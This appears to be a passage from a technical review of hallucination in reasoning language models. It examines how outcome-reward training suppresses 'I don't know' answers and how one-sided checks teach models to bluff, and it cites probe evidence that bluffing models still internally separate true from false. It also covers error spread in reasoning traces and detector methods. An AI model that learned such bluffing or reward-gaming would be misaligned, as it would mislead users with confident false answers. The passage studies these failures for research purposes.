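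Training does not necessarily teach the behavior that earns the best score, but a small example shows how GRPO can favor guessing. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, getting it right once, getting it wrong three times and saying "I don't know" four times. The table gives the advantage of each attempt under two scoring rules.

| Attempt | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
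|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (1 attempt) | +2.65 | +1.26 |
| Wrong answer (3 attempts) | −0.38 each | −1.26 each |
| "I don't know" (4 attempts) | −0.38 each | +0.63 each |
| All four answers together | +1.51 | −2.53 |
| All four abstentions together | −1.51 | +2.53 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training makes the model more likely to answer, even though three of its four answers were wrong. With the penalty, training makes it less likely to answer. If a question has no correct answer, every attempt earns 0 when there is no penalty, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Therefore, if outcome rewards make models answer unanswerable questions, the habit must carry over from questions that do have answers.

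### Refusals before and after training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether rewarding correct answers teaches models to guess. They used o3-mini to make competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They then trained four small models with reinforcement learning, once on the original problems only and once with 10% of them replaced by unsolvable ones. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

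In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting at 1 on a blackboard, then erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, which makes the erased number 7. The altered version doesn't specify that the numbers start at 1. Given this version, a model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with some unanswerable problems wrote that many sets of numbers fit and answered "I don't know".

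Standard training reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. The table compares the two kinds of training, with the standard result first. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and AMC 2023 contains ordinary competition problems.

| Model | Refusals: altered math problems | Refusals: SelfAware | Accuracy: AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
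| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Replacing a tenth of the training problems restored refusals in the three larger models but barely helped the smallest one on math. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on AMC 2023 and by at most 5 points on the four other math tests. Some of that drop may come from faulty training examples, since a manual check found that only about 87% of o3-mini's alterations were sound.

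The two runs for each model differ only in their data, so this is strong evidence that the choice of problems and rewards controls refusals, but weaker evidence about ordinary factual errors. Training rewarded refusals only on the altered problems. When a problem had a solution that the model could not find, a refusal scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. Training therefore encouraged the models to detect missing information, but not to admit the limits of their own knowledge. SelfAware does not test whether models admit those limits, because no one can answer its questions.

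*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that a vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, asks for clarification or otherwise expresses uncertainty. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

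Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained less often even on math and science questions from which the researchers had removed necessary context. But both models learned to reason by imitating R1's reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning of their own. The drop is therefore not direct evidence of what an outcome reward does, although the models may have copied habits that such a reward had produced in R1.

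A better test uses Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Recall mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and during preference training, which teaches a model to produce responses people prefer. It then fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on math and instruction-following tasks. The results were consistent across models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But the reward was not the only cause of poor abstention. On questions with missing context, recall had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

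Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer traces raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention either did not improve or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed. The traces often included doubts that were missing from the final answers, similar to the pattern in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, so training had not entirely removed their ability to abstain.

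### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation for the high hallucination rates they measured in reasoning models. They conclude that three properties of a 1-or-0 outcome reward lead to hallucination.

Their first theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model's weights. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer contributes nothing to the gradient and a correct one contributes a vector g. If the model is right with probability p, the average gradient is pg and its variance is

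variance = p(1 − p) × ‖g‖²

Li and Ng state that this variance is extremely high when p is small. In fact p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.01. What grows is the spread relative to the average:

√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p) / p)

This ratio is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. The result is correct in the form given in their proof, where the variance is high "relative to its mean". On a hard question, most attempts teach the model nothing, and an occasional success has a large effect. At p = 0.01, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer.

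Even with this noise, the average gradient points toward correct answers. The noise therefore explains why a model learns slowly or erratically on hard questions, but not why training would make it more likely to state something false.

The second theorem concerns entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Li and Ng argue that the search for rewarded answers forces entropy to stay above some minimum, and that high entropy makes hallucination more likely. But they assume the exploration that their proof is meant to derive. They require the model to give every unexplored output a probability of at least ε, which immediately implies a minimum entropy. The reward doesn't impose this requirement, since a model that always gives the same correct answer earns the maximum reward with zero entropy.

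High entropy does not necessarily mean more hallucination either, because a model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same true answer or several methods of solving an equation. To connect entropy to hallucination, Li and Ng would need to show that the additional variety consists of false claims.

According to the third theorem, a model that is certain of a wrong answer receives no gradient, because it never produces a correct answer and so never earns a reward. This explains why an outcome reward can fail to correct a confident mistake, but the theorem does not show that training makes a model certain of a wrong answer. If the model was already certain before training, its hallucination rate on that question has not changed.

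The same calculation applies to a model that always responds "I don't know", since it earns 0 every time. On a question the model cannot solve, training should therefore preserve an abstention just as well as a false answer, according to the theorem. The loss of refusals that Song and colleagues observed needs a different explanation. For example, training on solvable problems might make the model more likely to answer unsolvable ones, because both use the same weights. Li and Ng leave out this effect because they analyze each question separately.

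### A reward for true steps

Li and Ng's proposed remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), scores the trace as well as the answer. A separate model compares each sentence of the trace with Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me think". The total reward is

R = answer reward + average sentence score

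Ordinary GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, but FSPO adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If an attempt has an advantage of +1.2, the tokens of a contradicted sentence receive −1.2 instead. Likewise, if an attempt has a negative advantage, the tokens of a supported sentence receive a positive one.

Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 math problems. They applied the sentence scores to the factual questions and used ordinary rewards for math. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers before and after training.

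| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The gains are large, but the before-and-after comparison also includes the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. All three models started below chance on HaluEval, so some of the improvement there may come from learning the required answer format.

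In a more informative comparison, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data with GRPO, once with only the answer reward and once with the sentence scores added to the total reward but no sentence-by-sentence adjustment. FSPO did better than both on MATH-500 and HaluEval. This supports the view that rewarding only the final answer leaves false steps uncorrected, and that identifying the false sentences during training helps.

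The comparison does not test the theorems. FSPO adds factual information that the answer reward lacks, so it could reduce hallucination even if noisy gradients did not contribute to it. A test of the first theorem would reduce the noise without adding information, for example by sampling many more attempts per question, and then measure whether hallucination falls. FSPO also does not reward abstention. An "I don't know" still earns no answer reward, and the checker would probably treat it as neutral.

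### When an unchecked answer pays

Song and colleagues could reward refusals because they knew which problems were unanswerable. In many tasks, a program can check one kind of answer but not the alternative. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when a reward based on such a one-sided check teaches a model to bluff.

In one task, a model reads a Python function and labels it buggy or correct. To label it buggy, the model must supply an input that makes the function fail, and a program can confirm the failure. No set of tests can prove that a function is correct, so the model receives a reward of r for a confirmed bug, 0 for an invalid input, and b for answering "correct", whether or not the function is correct.

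On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. "Buggy" earns r with probability p, the chance that the model's input works. Suppose k of the n attempts in a GRPO group are bluffs. Their average reward is b and that of the other attempts is pr, so the group average is (kb + (n − k)pr) / n. Subtracting this from each reward gives the expected advantages:

advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

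advantage of an honest attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

Honest attempts gain whenever pr is greater than b. Before reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model supplied valid inputs about 73.5% of the time. With p = 0.735, the payoff ratio r/b must exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36, for honest attempts to gain. These formulas omit standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov trained without that division because it moves the threshold.

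The calculation so far covers only buggy functions. On a correct function, the answer "correct" is true and the answer "buggy" can never earn anything, so training pushes the model toward "correct". That push carries over to the buggy functions because the model uses the same weights for both. To include it, let h be the probability that the model calls a given function buggy. The expected push from that function's group is proportional to

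h(1 − h) × (average reward for "buggy" − average reward for "correct")

The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model is undecided, and it falls to zero when all its attempts agree. Let W_t be the sum of h(1 − h) over buggy functions and W_o the sum over correct ones. Let p̃ be the success rate on buggy functions weighted by h(1 − h), and let s measure how strongly updates on correct functions affect the verdict on buggy ones, relative to updates on other buggy functions. The total push toward honesty on buggy functions is then proportional to

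W_t × (p̃r − b) − s × W_o × b

Dividing by W_t × b shows that it is positive when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × W_o / W_t

If the penalty for a wrong verdict on the other class is c instead of b, κ is multiplied by c/b. The derivation assumes small training steps and replaces the many interactions between individual functions with averages.

For the coding model, p̃ was 0.67 and 1 + κ was 1.9 to 2.0 at the start, so honesty should rise immediately only if r/b is above about 2.9. As training continues, the model's answers become nearly unanimous on the correct functions. W_o then shrinks, κ falls toward 0, and the threshold returns to about 1.36.

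### The early dip and the upper limit

The training runs followed this pattern. Before reinforcement learning, the coding model called 66% of buggy functions buggy and 80% of correct functions correct.

| Payoff ratio r/b | Buggy functions called buggy: step 30 | Buggy functions called buggy: step 100 | Correct functions called correct: step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.70 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
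| 2.72 | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| 4.08 | 100% | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.29, just below the threshold, the model ended up calling every function correct. At 1.70 it also stopped reporting bugs for a while, but it was recovering when training ended. A separate run at 1.70 without any correct functions had no early dip in bug reports, as the theory predicts, but without correct functions to discourage these reports, the model was soon calling every function buggy.

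At the highest ratio, however, the reward for finding bugs was so large that its effect spread to the correct functions, and the model called more than half of them buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements made before training to predict the ratio above which this happens. For the coding model, it is about 3, almost the same as the ratio at which honesty should rise from the first step, so it is hard to choose a reward that avoids both the dip and false reports of bugs. A second coding model, Phi-3.5-mini, behaved similarly, but each row of the table comes from a single run.

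Training can also raise p, which lowers the ratio needed. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles that list facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. The model could show that a conclusion does not follow by listing everything that does, which a program can check. It could also bluff by claiming without proof that the conclusion follows, and the experimenters deliberately rewarded that claim. They compared the checked reward with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checked one rewarded improvement.

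With pr/b at 0.95, slightly below the threshold, honest verdicts first became much less frequent in all four checked runs. They then recovered, and after 160 steps these runs gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where it was right. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. In the checked runs, p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put pr/b above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to get better at honest answers before it stops trying them. Comparing the checked and lottery runs gives unusually good causal evidence, because they differ only in whether valid answers earn more reward than invalid ones.

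The race also suggests starting training with a high pr/b ratio and lowering it later. In one run, the researchers trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95 times the original threshold. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest, because by then its success rate was high enough for the lower reward to suffice.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Bottman and Oblomkov gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to each reward and dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change the incentives, but it makes the rewards 1 for a correct answer, λ / (1 + λ) for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. On this scale, the model earns a partial reward for "I don't know" without any check of whether it could have solved the problem, and it has to risk a wrong answer to earn more.

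When the model answered, it was right on 70.1% of the problems. If its accuracy stayed the same, a reward above about 0.70 for saying "I don't know" would be higher than the average reward for answering, and training should push the model to always abstain. There is no κ here because the task has only one class of problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent value of "I don't know" | Abstentions after 100 steps |
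|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

When abstaining earned a reward of 0.75, the model still answered 94% of the problems. Its accuracy on those it answered rose above 75% within 40 steps, so answering became the better choice. With a reward of 0.90, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering. The reward above which the model stops answering therefore lies between 0.75 and 0.90 in these runs, higher than predicted for a model that does not improve.

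These results complicate the advice to penalize errors. By the payoff argument, a model facing a penalty of about 9 should still answer problems on which it is more than 90% sure. But the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It seems to have learned one policy for the whole set of problems rather than a separate decision for each. Abstention was somewhat selective at 0.75, where the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times in eight and on 1% of the others.

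The outcome may depend on the model and the prompt. This model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and its prompt told it to write "I don't know" if it was not sure, apparently without stating the penalty. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty so that a model can adjust to it. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Mohamadi and colleagues found in 2025 that one penalty made the model abstain too often for a time, and a harsher one made it abstain on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov also describe KARL, a 2026 method whose developers found that a fixed reward for abstaining made early over-abstention permanent, so they trained the model to explore before teaching it when to abstain.

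### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that has learned to bluff may no longer be able to tell true answers from false ones, or it may only have stopped reporting the difference. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the logic puzzles before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

The probe still separated puzzles with a valid conclusion from those without one well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its scores had shifted. At its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the puzzles without a valid conclusion as having one, in line with the false answers the models now gave. In models that had stayed honest or become honest again, the original cutoff was still 91% to 99.6% accurate.

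Reinforcement learning had therefore moved the model's internal states toward the bluff, but those states still differed between true and false cases. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in the commit-abstain circuit, whose separate components carried more information about whether to answer than the model's final choice reflected. The probe result is another reason to doubt Yao and colleagues' claim that partial training erases such information. However, it comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and an artificial task, and nobody edited the internal states to test whether the model could use the remaining difference to answer honestly.

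## How errors start and spread inside a reasoning trace

Training with outcome rewards can leave false steps in the reasoning trace uncorrected, and several studies have examined where these steps come from and why the model builds on them. An error that appears twice in a trace has not necessarily spread. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 sources, distinguishes repetition from dependent reuse. If a trace misstates a museum's closing time in step 3 and again in step 9, the model may have drawn on the same faulty memory both times. The error has spread only if step 9 would have been different without step 3.

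### A score meant to measure depth of reasoning

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for the origin of bad steps in the model's internal state. The first author also led the work on *ReDeEP*, and the method is similar. Earlier studies had suggested that the early layers of a transformer mostly pass information along, while later layers do more of the reasoning. A step that requires real reasoning should therefore change the model's prediction late in the network. The reasoning score of a step is

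reasoning score = average of JSD(final prediction, prediction at layer j)

The average covers all tokens in the step and a set of late layers j. The prediction at layer j comes from the logit lens, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *ReDeEP* also uses. For example, if a step has two tokens and the set has two layers, divergences of 0 and 0 for one token and 0.12 and 0.04 for the other give a score of 0.04.

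Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern matching, because the model's word choice is already fixed and the late layers add nothing. They interpret a higher score as a sign that the late layers are still combining information from the context. They also consider a very high score a bad sign, and classify a step as overthinking if its score multiplied by 100,000 is above 4.

They tested this interpretation on 300 school math problems. GPT-4o had added an irrelevant remark to each one, as in the earlier GSM-NoOp dataset. A model that matches patterns may use the remark in its calculation. They kept the correct solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and asked GPT-4o to rate how much the remark misled each step. Misled steps had significantly lower scores.

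The result could also mean that the reasoning score separated copied text from new text, rather than shallow reasoning from deep reasoning. A misled step probably repeats words from the remark, and copied words are easy to predict. *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025), which uses a similar measure, includes an example in which early and final predictions barely differ for text that draws on earlier content.

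### Three patterns in hallucinated traces

Sun and colleagues compared a correct and a hallucinated trace for one of these problems and tested the patterns they found on a dataset they built, ReTruthQA. It contains 2,144 traces for 329 math, science and multi-hop questions. To label a trace as hallucinated, they restarted the model from different points in it and looked for a step after which more than 90% of 16 continuations failed. They also removed wrong traces with obviously bad logic, so that the remaining wrong traces would be persuasive.

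Hallucinated traces had more unstable scores in their first half. The measure of instability is the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation / mean

Scores of 1, 5, 1 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so their coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.67. Scores of 3, 3.2, 2.8 and 3 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.14, so their CV is 0.05. The proposed explanation is that the low scores come from pattern matching and the high ones from attempts to check it, which sometimes go too far. However, step length could also produce a high CV, because a step's score is an average over its tokens, so a trace with many very short steps will have noisier scores.

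Late in a hallucinated trace, the model also attended more to suspect earlier steps. For each step in the last quarter of the trace, Sun and colleagues found the five earlier steps that received the most attention. They then calculated the share that were suspect, meaning steps that scored at least 4 or fell in the lowest quarter of the trace's scores. They interpret a high share as the model returning to its own mistakes.

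But they did not check whether the suspect steps were false, and the share can rise even if attention is random. The lowest quarter always contains 25% of the steps, so random attention gives a share of 0.25 if no other steps score at least 4, and 0.40 if another 15% do. A trace with more extreme scores will therefore seem to return to faulty steps more often.

The remaining pattern is overthinking, in which a high-scoring step overturns correct work. Sun and colleagues selected points in hallucinated traces where the score rose by more than 1 to above 4. They used GPT-4o to compare the steps before and after each jump with the correct answer, and the earlier step agreed with it more often. Higher-scoring steps usually had lower perplexity (more predictable text), but the steps after these jumps had higher perplexity than steps from stable stretches of truthful traces.

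All the jumps came from traces that ended in hallucination, so the reasoning had to go from correct to wrong somewhere in each one. To show that a jump signals overthinking, the researchers would need to examine similar jumps in truthful traces, where a high score might reflect a successful correction.

### A detector built on the patterns

The detector adds up four quantities:

H = α₁ × average score + α₂ × instability + α₃ × attention to suspect steps + α₄ × correlation of score with perplexity

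A high H means the trace is probably hallucinated. Sun and colleagues chose the weights separately for each model and subject. The table gives the weights for judging single traces and the resulting AUC.

| Model and questions | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | α₄ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, math | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, science | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.65 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, multi-hop | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.74 |
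| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, math | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, science | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, multi-hop | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

Only attention to suspect steps has a positive weight in every row. For the 7B model, the best rival method had an AUC of 0.75 on math, and a prompted GPT-4o did better than the detector on science, with an AUC of 0.70. The math test had at most 57 traces of each kind, so the standard error is about 0.04, roughly as large as the detector's lead.

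The detector did worse in an outside test. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) applied it to two other reasoning models with 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions each. The detector's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.65, and at least two rival methods beat it on every set.

### Depth of reasoning or a late change in the prediction?

If shallow reasoning caused hallucination, a low average depth score should predict it, and α₁, the weight on that score, should be negative. But Sun and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more. The best α₁ was zero in five of the six cases, and in the sixth a higher average score predicted hallucination. The average depth of a trace, as they measure it, gives little support to their account.

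*ReDeEP* uses a very similar measure but interprets a large late change as a sign of hallucination. With the reasoning score, such a change counts as deep reasoning unless it is extreme. Neither measure can distinguish a late change that corrects the prediction from one that spoils it.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the same divergence to find the layer where the prediction for each token settles, and interprets late settling as effort. It does not treat early settling as a fault, because simple tokens need less computation. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that late-settling tokens are too common to be a useful signal on their own.

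The score clearly measures how much a prediction changes in the late layers, but no one has proven that this change is reasoning. Researchers could test this by varying how many steps a problem requires while keeping its wording similar, or by disabling the late layers during one step and checking whether the reasoning fails.

### Rewarding a higher score

Sun and colleagues blame outcome rewards for both shallow and overthinking steps. This link is indirect, because their patterns come from distilled models that had no reinforcement learning of their own. As a remedy they propose GRPO-R, which gives step t an additional reward of

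R̃(t) − R̃(t + 1)

A step's R̃ is its reasoning score multiplied by a small weight, or zero if the score is above 4. The credit for a step is the sum of all rewards from that step onward. The differences between consecutive steps' R̃ values cancel in this sum, so each step receives the outcome reward plus its own R̃, before GRPO standardizes the rewards. For example, if a correct trace has three steps with scores of 3, 1 and 5, the weight is 0.1 and the outcome reward is 1, the steps receive 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0.

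The paper's appendix gives a different rule, which caps scores at 4 instead of setting higher ones to zero. Under that rule, an overthinking step gets the same reward as the deepest acceptable one, so training would not discourage it. Neither rule checks whether a step is true, whereas Li and Ng's FSPO does. The paper's theorem on generalization holds for any bounded reward and uses no property specific to the reasoning score.

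Sun and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,000 math problems. The one distilled from R1 scored 77.0% on MATH-500 after ordinary GRPO and 78.8% after GRPO-R. On the Diamond set of GPQA, a science test, it scored 35.9% after GRPO and 41.4% after GRPO-R, but on the extended set it did slightly worse after GRPO-R. The gain on AIME 2024, from 33.3% to 36.7%, is one problem in 30. These tests measure whether answers are correct, so they don't show whether the traces contained fewer false steps.

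### Do models recover from a false step?

ReTruthQA's hallucinated traces are those the model could no longer correct, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often a false step leads to a false answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this directly by altering correct traces from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They intervened at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had each model continue its own altered trace eight times.

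Some interventions added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, written by another model, to the reasoning trace. One false fact was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives that number with a 5 in front, minus 10. In most settings, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and early interventions did more harm than late ones.

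von Recum and colleagues link recovery to expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". Paraphrasing a trace made these expressions rarer and lowered accuracy, although the content stayed the same. Recovery could also be expensive, since irrelevant or misleading insertions lengthened some traces by more than 200%.

This is strong evidence that a single false statement need not spread. But all nine models had already solved every problem in the test, and another model wrote the errors. A model may find its own mistakes harder to notice, because whatever caused the mistake can also make it look right. Errors are also harder to find in some tasks. When von Recum and colleagues asked o3 to locate the first wrong step in a trace, it succeeded on 91.0% of arithmetic problems but only 64.3% of word-sorting problems.

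In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made without intervention. Claude 4.5 labeled whether each step introduced something false or unsupported, and whether the trace up to that point had gone wrong as a whole.

| Model | Steps that introduce an error | Steps at which the trace has gone wrong | Hallucinated final answers |
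|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.0% | 50.7% | 66.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.7% | 27.6% | 48.3% |

The difference between the first two columns is consistent with errors persisting after the step that introduces them. Lu and colleagues also trained probes to estimate both labels from the model's internal state. In their example traces, the estimate for the whole trace rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps.

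Their method favors this result. Training penalizes the probe when its estimate for the whole trace is lower than its estimate for the current step, but not when it is higher. The researchers also filtered out traces with a "severe logical epiphany", which presumably means a sudden recovery. They did not alter any steps to test whether later ones depended on them.

Yu and colleagues point out that a model can accept a correction and still give the wrong answer. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) therefore inserts corrections before, at or after the first hallucination, and separately measures whether the model accepts the correction and whether its final answer changes.

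### Facts that a model knows but misstates

Models sometimes make false statements while reasoning about things they get right when asked separately. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 math problems. When the final answer was wrong, a larger model located the first sentence that made the solution go wrong. If that sentence contradicted the problem or an earlier step, the researchers classified the error as a context conflict. If the sentence was false in itself, the larger model rewrote it as a separate question for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers classified the error as a knowledge gap if Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered this question incorrectly, and as a misstatement of something it knew if it answered correctly.

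In one trace, a related model had to add up the proper divisors of 220. It listed all eleven correctly but gave their sum as 304 instead of 284.

| Judge | Correct answers | Known fact misstated | Context conflict | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 66.3% | 22.8% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.4% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

Misstated known facts account for 68% of the wrong answers according to one judge and 59% according to the other. Most of these misstatements are calculation errors. The judging instructions define a factual error as a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem, and give 7 × 8 = 54 as an example. The percentages may therefore not apply to facts such as birthdays.

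Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to interference from the rest of the trace, but their test, in which the model repeats a failed calculation separately, cannot distinguish interference from chance. Suppose a model gets each calculation right 99.5% of the time, whatever the context, and a trace contains 200 calculations. The probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The model will still be right 99.5% of the time when it repeats a failed calculation, so Hu and colleagues would attribute nearly every error to the context even though the context had no effect. A better control would generate the same step many times in its original context. If the model usually gets it right there too, the context is not the main cause.

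Another experiment suggests that context does interfere to some extent. Adding irrelevant conditions to the questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 89.7% to 75.1% and that of the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 94.8% to 81.5%. However, these conditions were in the question rather than the trace, and any that accidentally changed the correct answer would also have lowered the score.

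The proposed remedy, SSC-GRPO, compares each step with other attempts at the same problem and favors steps that agree with them. This could reduce both errors that come from chance and errors that come from context. After training, the share of answers that misstated a known fact fell from 22.8% to 16.9%, and the share of correct answers rose to 72.2%. Hu and colleagues did not report the same breakdown for ordinary GRPO, which also improved accuracy. GRPO averaged 64.3 across seven benchmarks, and SSC-GRPO averaged 66.0.

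A model may also favor a wrong answer before the trace begins. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how confident three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were in each answer choice before any reasoning. When a model was more confident, it wrote shorter reasoning that more often supported its original choice. When it was confident in a wrong answer, its final answer tended to be wrong too. The evidence is correlational, and keeping a confident answer is sensible when the confidence is justified. None of the three is a reasoning model, so the pattern might be weaker in models that learned to backtrack.

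### Memorized links and skipped steps

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced two other kinds of false step to training. They trained small transformers from scratch on graphs of nodes and directed links, where a node can stand for a person and a link for a relation. The model has to write a path from one node to another, much as a reasoning trace goes from one claim to the next. Since the researchers know every link, they can tell exactly which steps are false.

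In path reuse, the model follows a memorized link instead of the context. For example, the prompt may list the links John → Kim and Kim → Scott, but the model writes John → Scott because it learned that link from other examples. A RAG system makes a similar error when it answers from parametric knowledge that differs from the retrieved document.

Dai and colleagues found that, early in training on a 10-node graph, a model used links that were not in the prompt. It learned which links existed before it learned to use only those in the prompt. When trained on 20% of the roughly four million available examples, it gradually learned to follow the prompt. When trained on 0.1%, it kept using links from outside the prompt, even as its training loss continued to fall.

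In path compression, a model collapses several steps into a shortcut. One experiment used graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into communities, with fewer links between communities than within them. The prompt didn't list the links, so the model had to recall them from memory. Accuracy fell as training continued, from 97% to 85% in a graph with 50 communities and from 100% to 98% in one with 10. In a graph where the researchers examined the errors, the most common was a jump to a node three links away. The jumps tended to skip poorly connected nodes and land on well-connected ones.

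Dai and colleagues suspect that the model confuses the next node with nodes that often follow soon after. Suppose node A has links to five minor nodes, and all five lead to a hub, H. Each minor node is the correct next step 20% of the time. If the model gives a weight of 0.8 to the next position and 0.2 to the one after it, each minor node gets 0.8 × 20% = 16%, while H gets 20%. H becomes the most probable next node, although A has no link to it.

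The controlled training runs give good evidence for both effects in small transformers. It is less clear that compression causes errors in large language models, because compression developed over repeated passes through the same paths, and large models are trained on much of their text only a few times. Dai and colleagues also trained models on paths rewritten as short stories about people. These models left out more people late in training than at their best point early on, but a story that leaves someone out doesn't state a false relation.

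Further training partly reversed the compression. Reinforcement learning that rewarded valid links raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Fine-tuning on correct paths raised it by at most about 20 points and sometimes made the model worse. The reinforcement learning reward depends on whether the links are valid, so it is closer to FSPO's reward for true steps than to an outcome reward.

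### Altering facts to follow instructions

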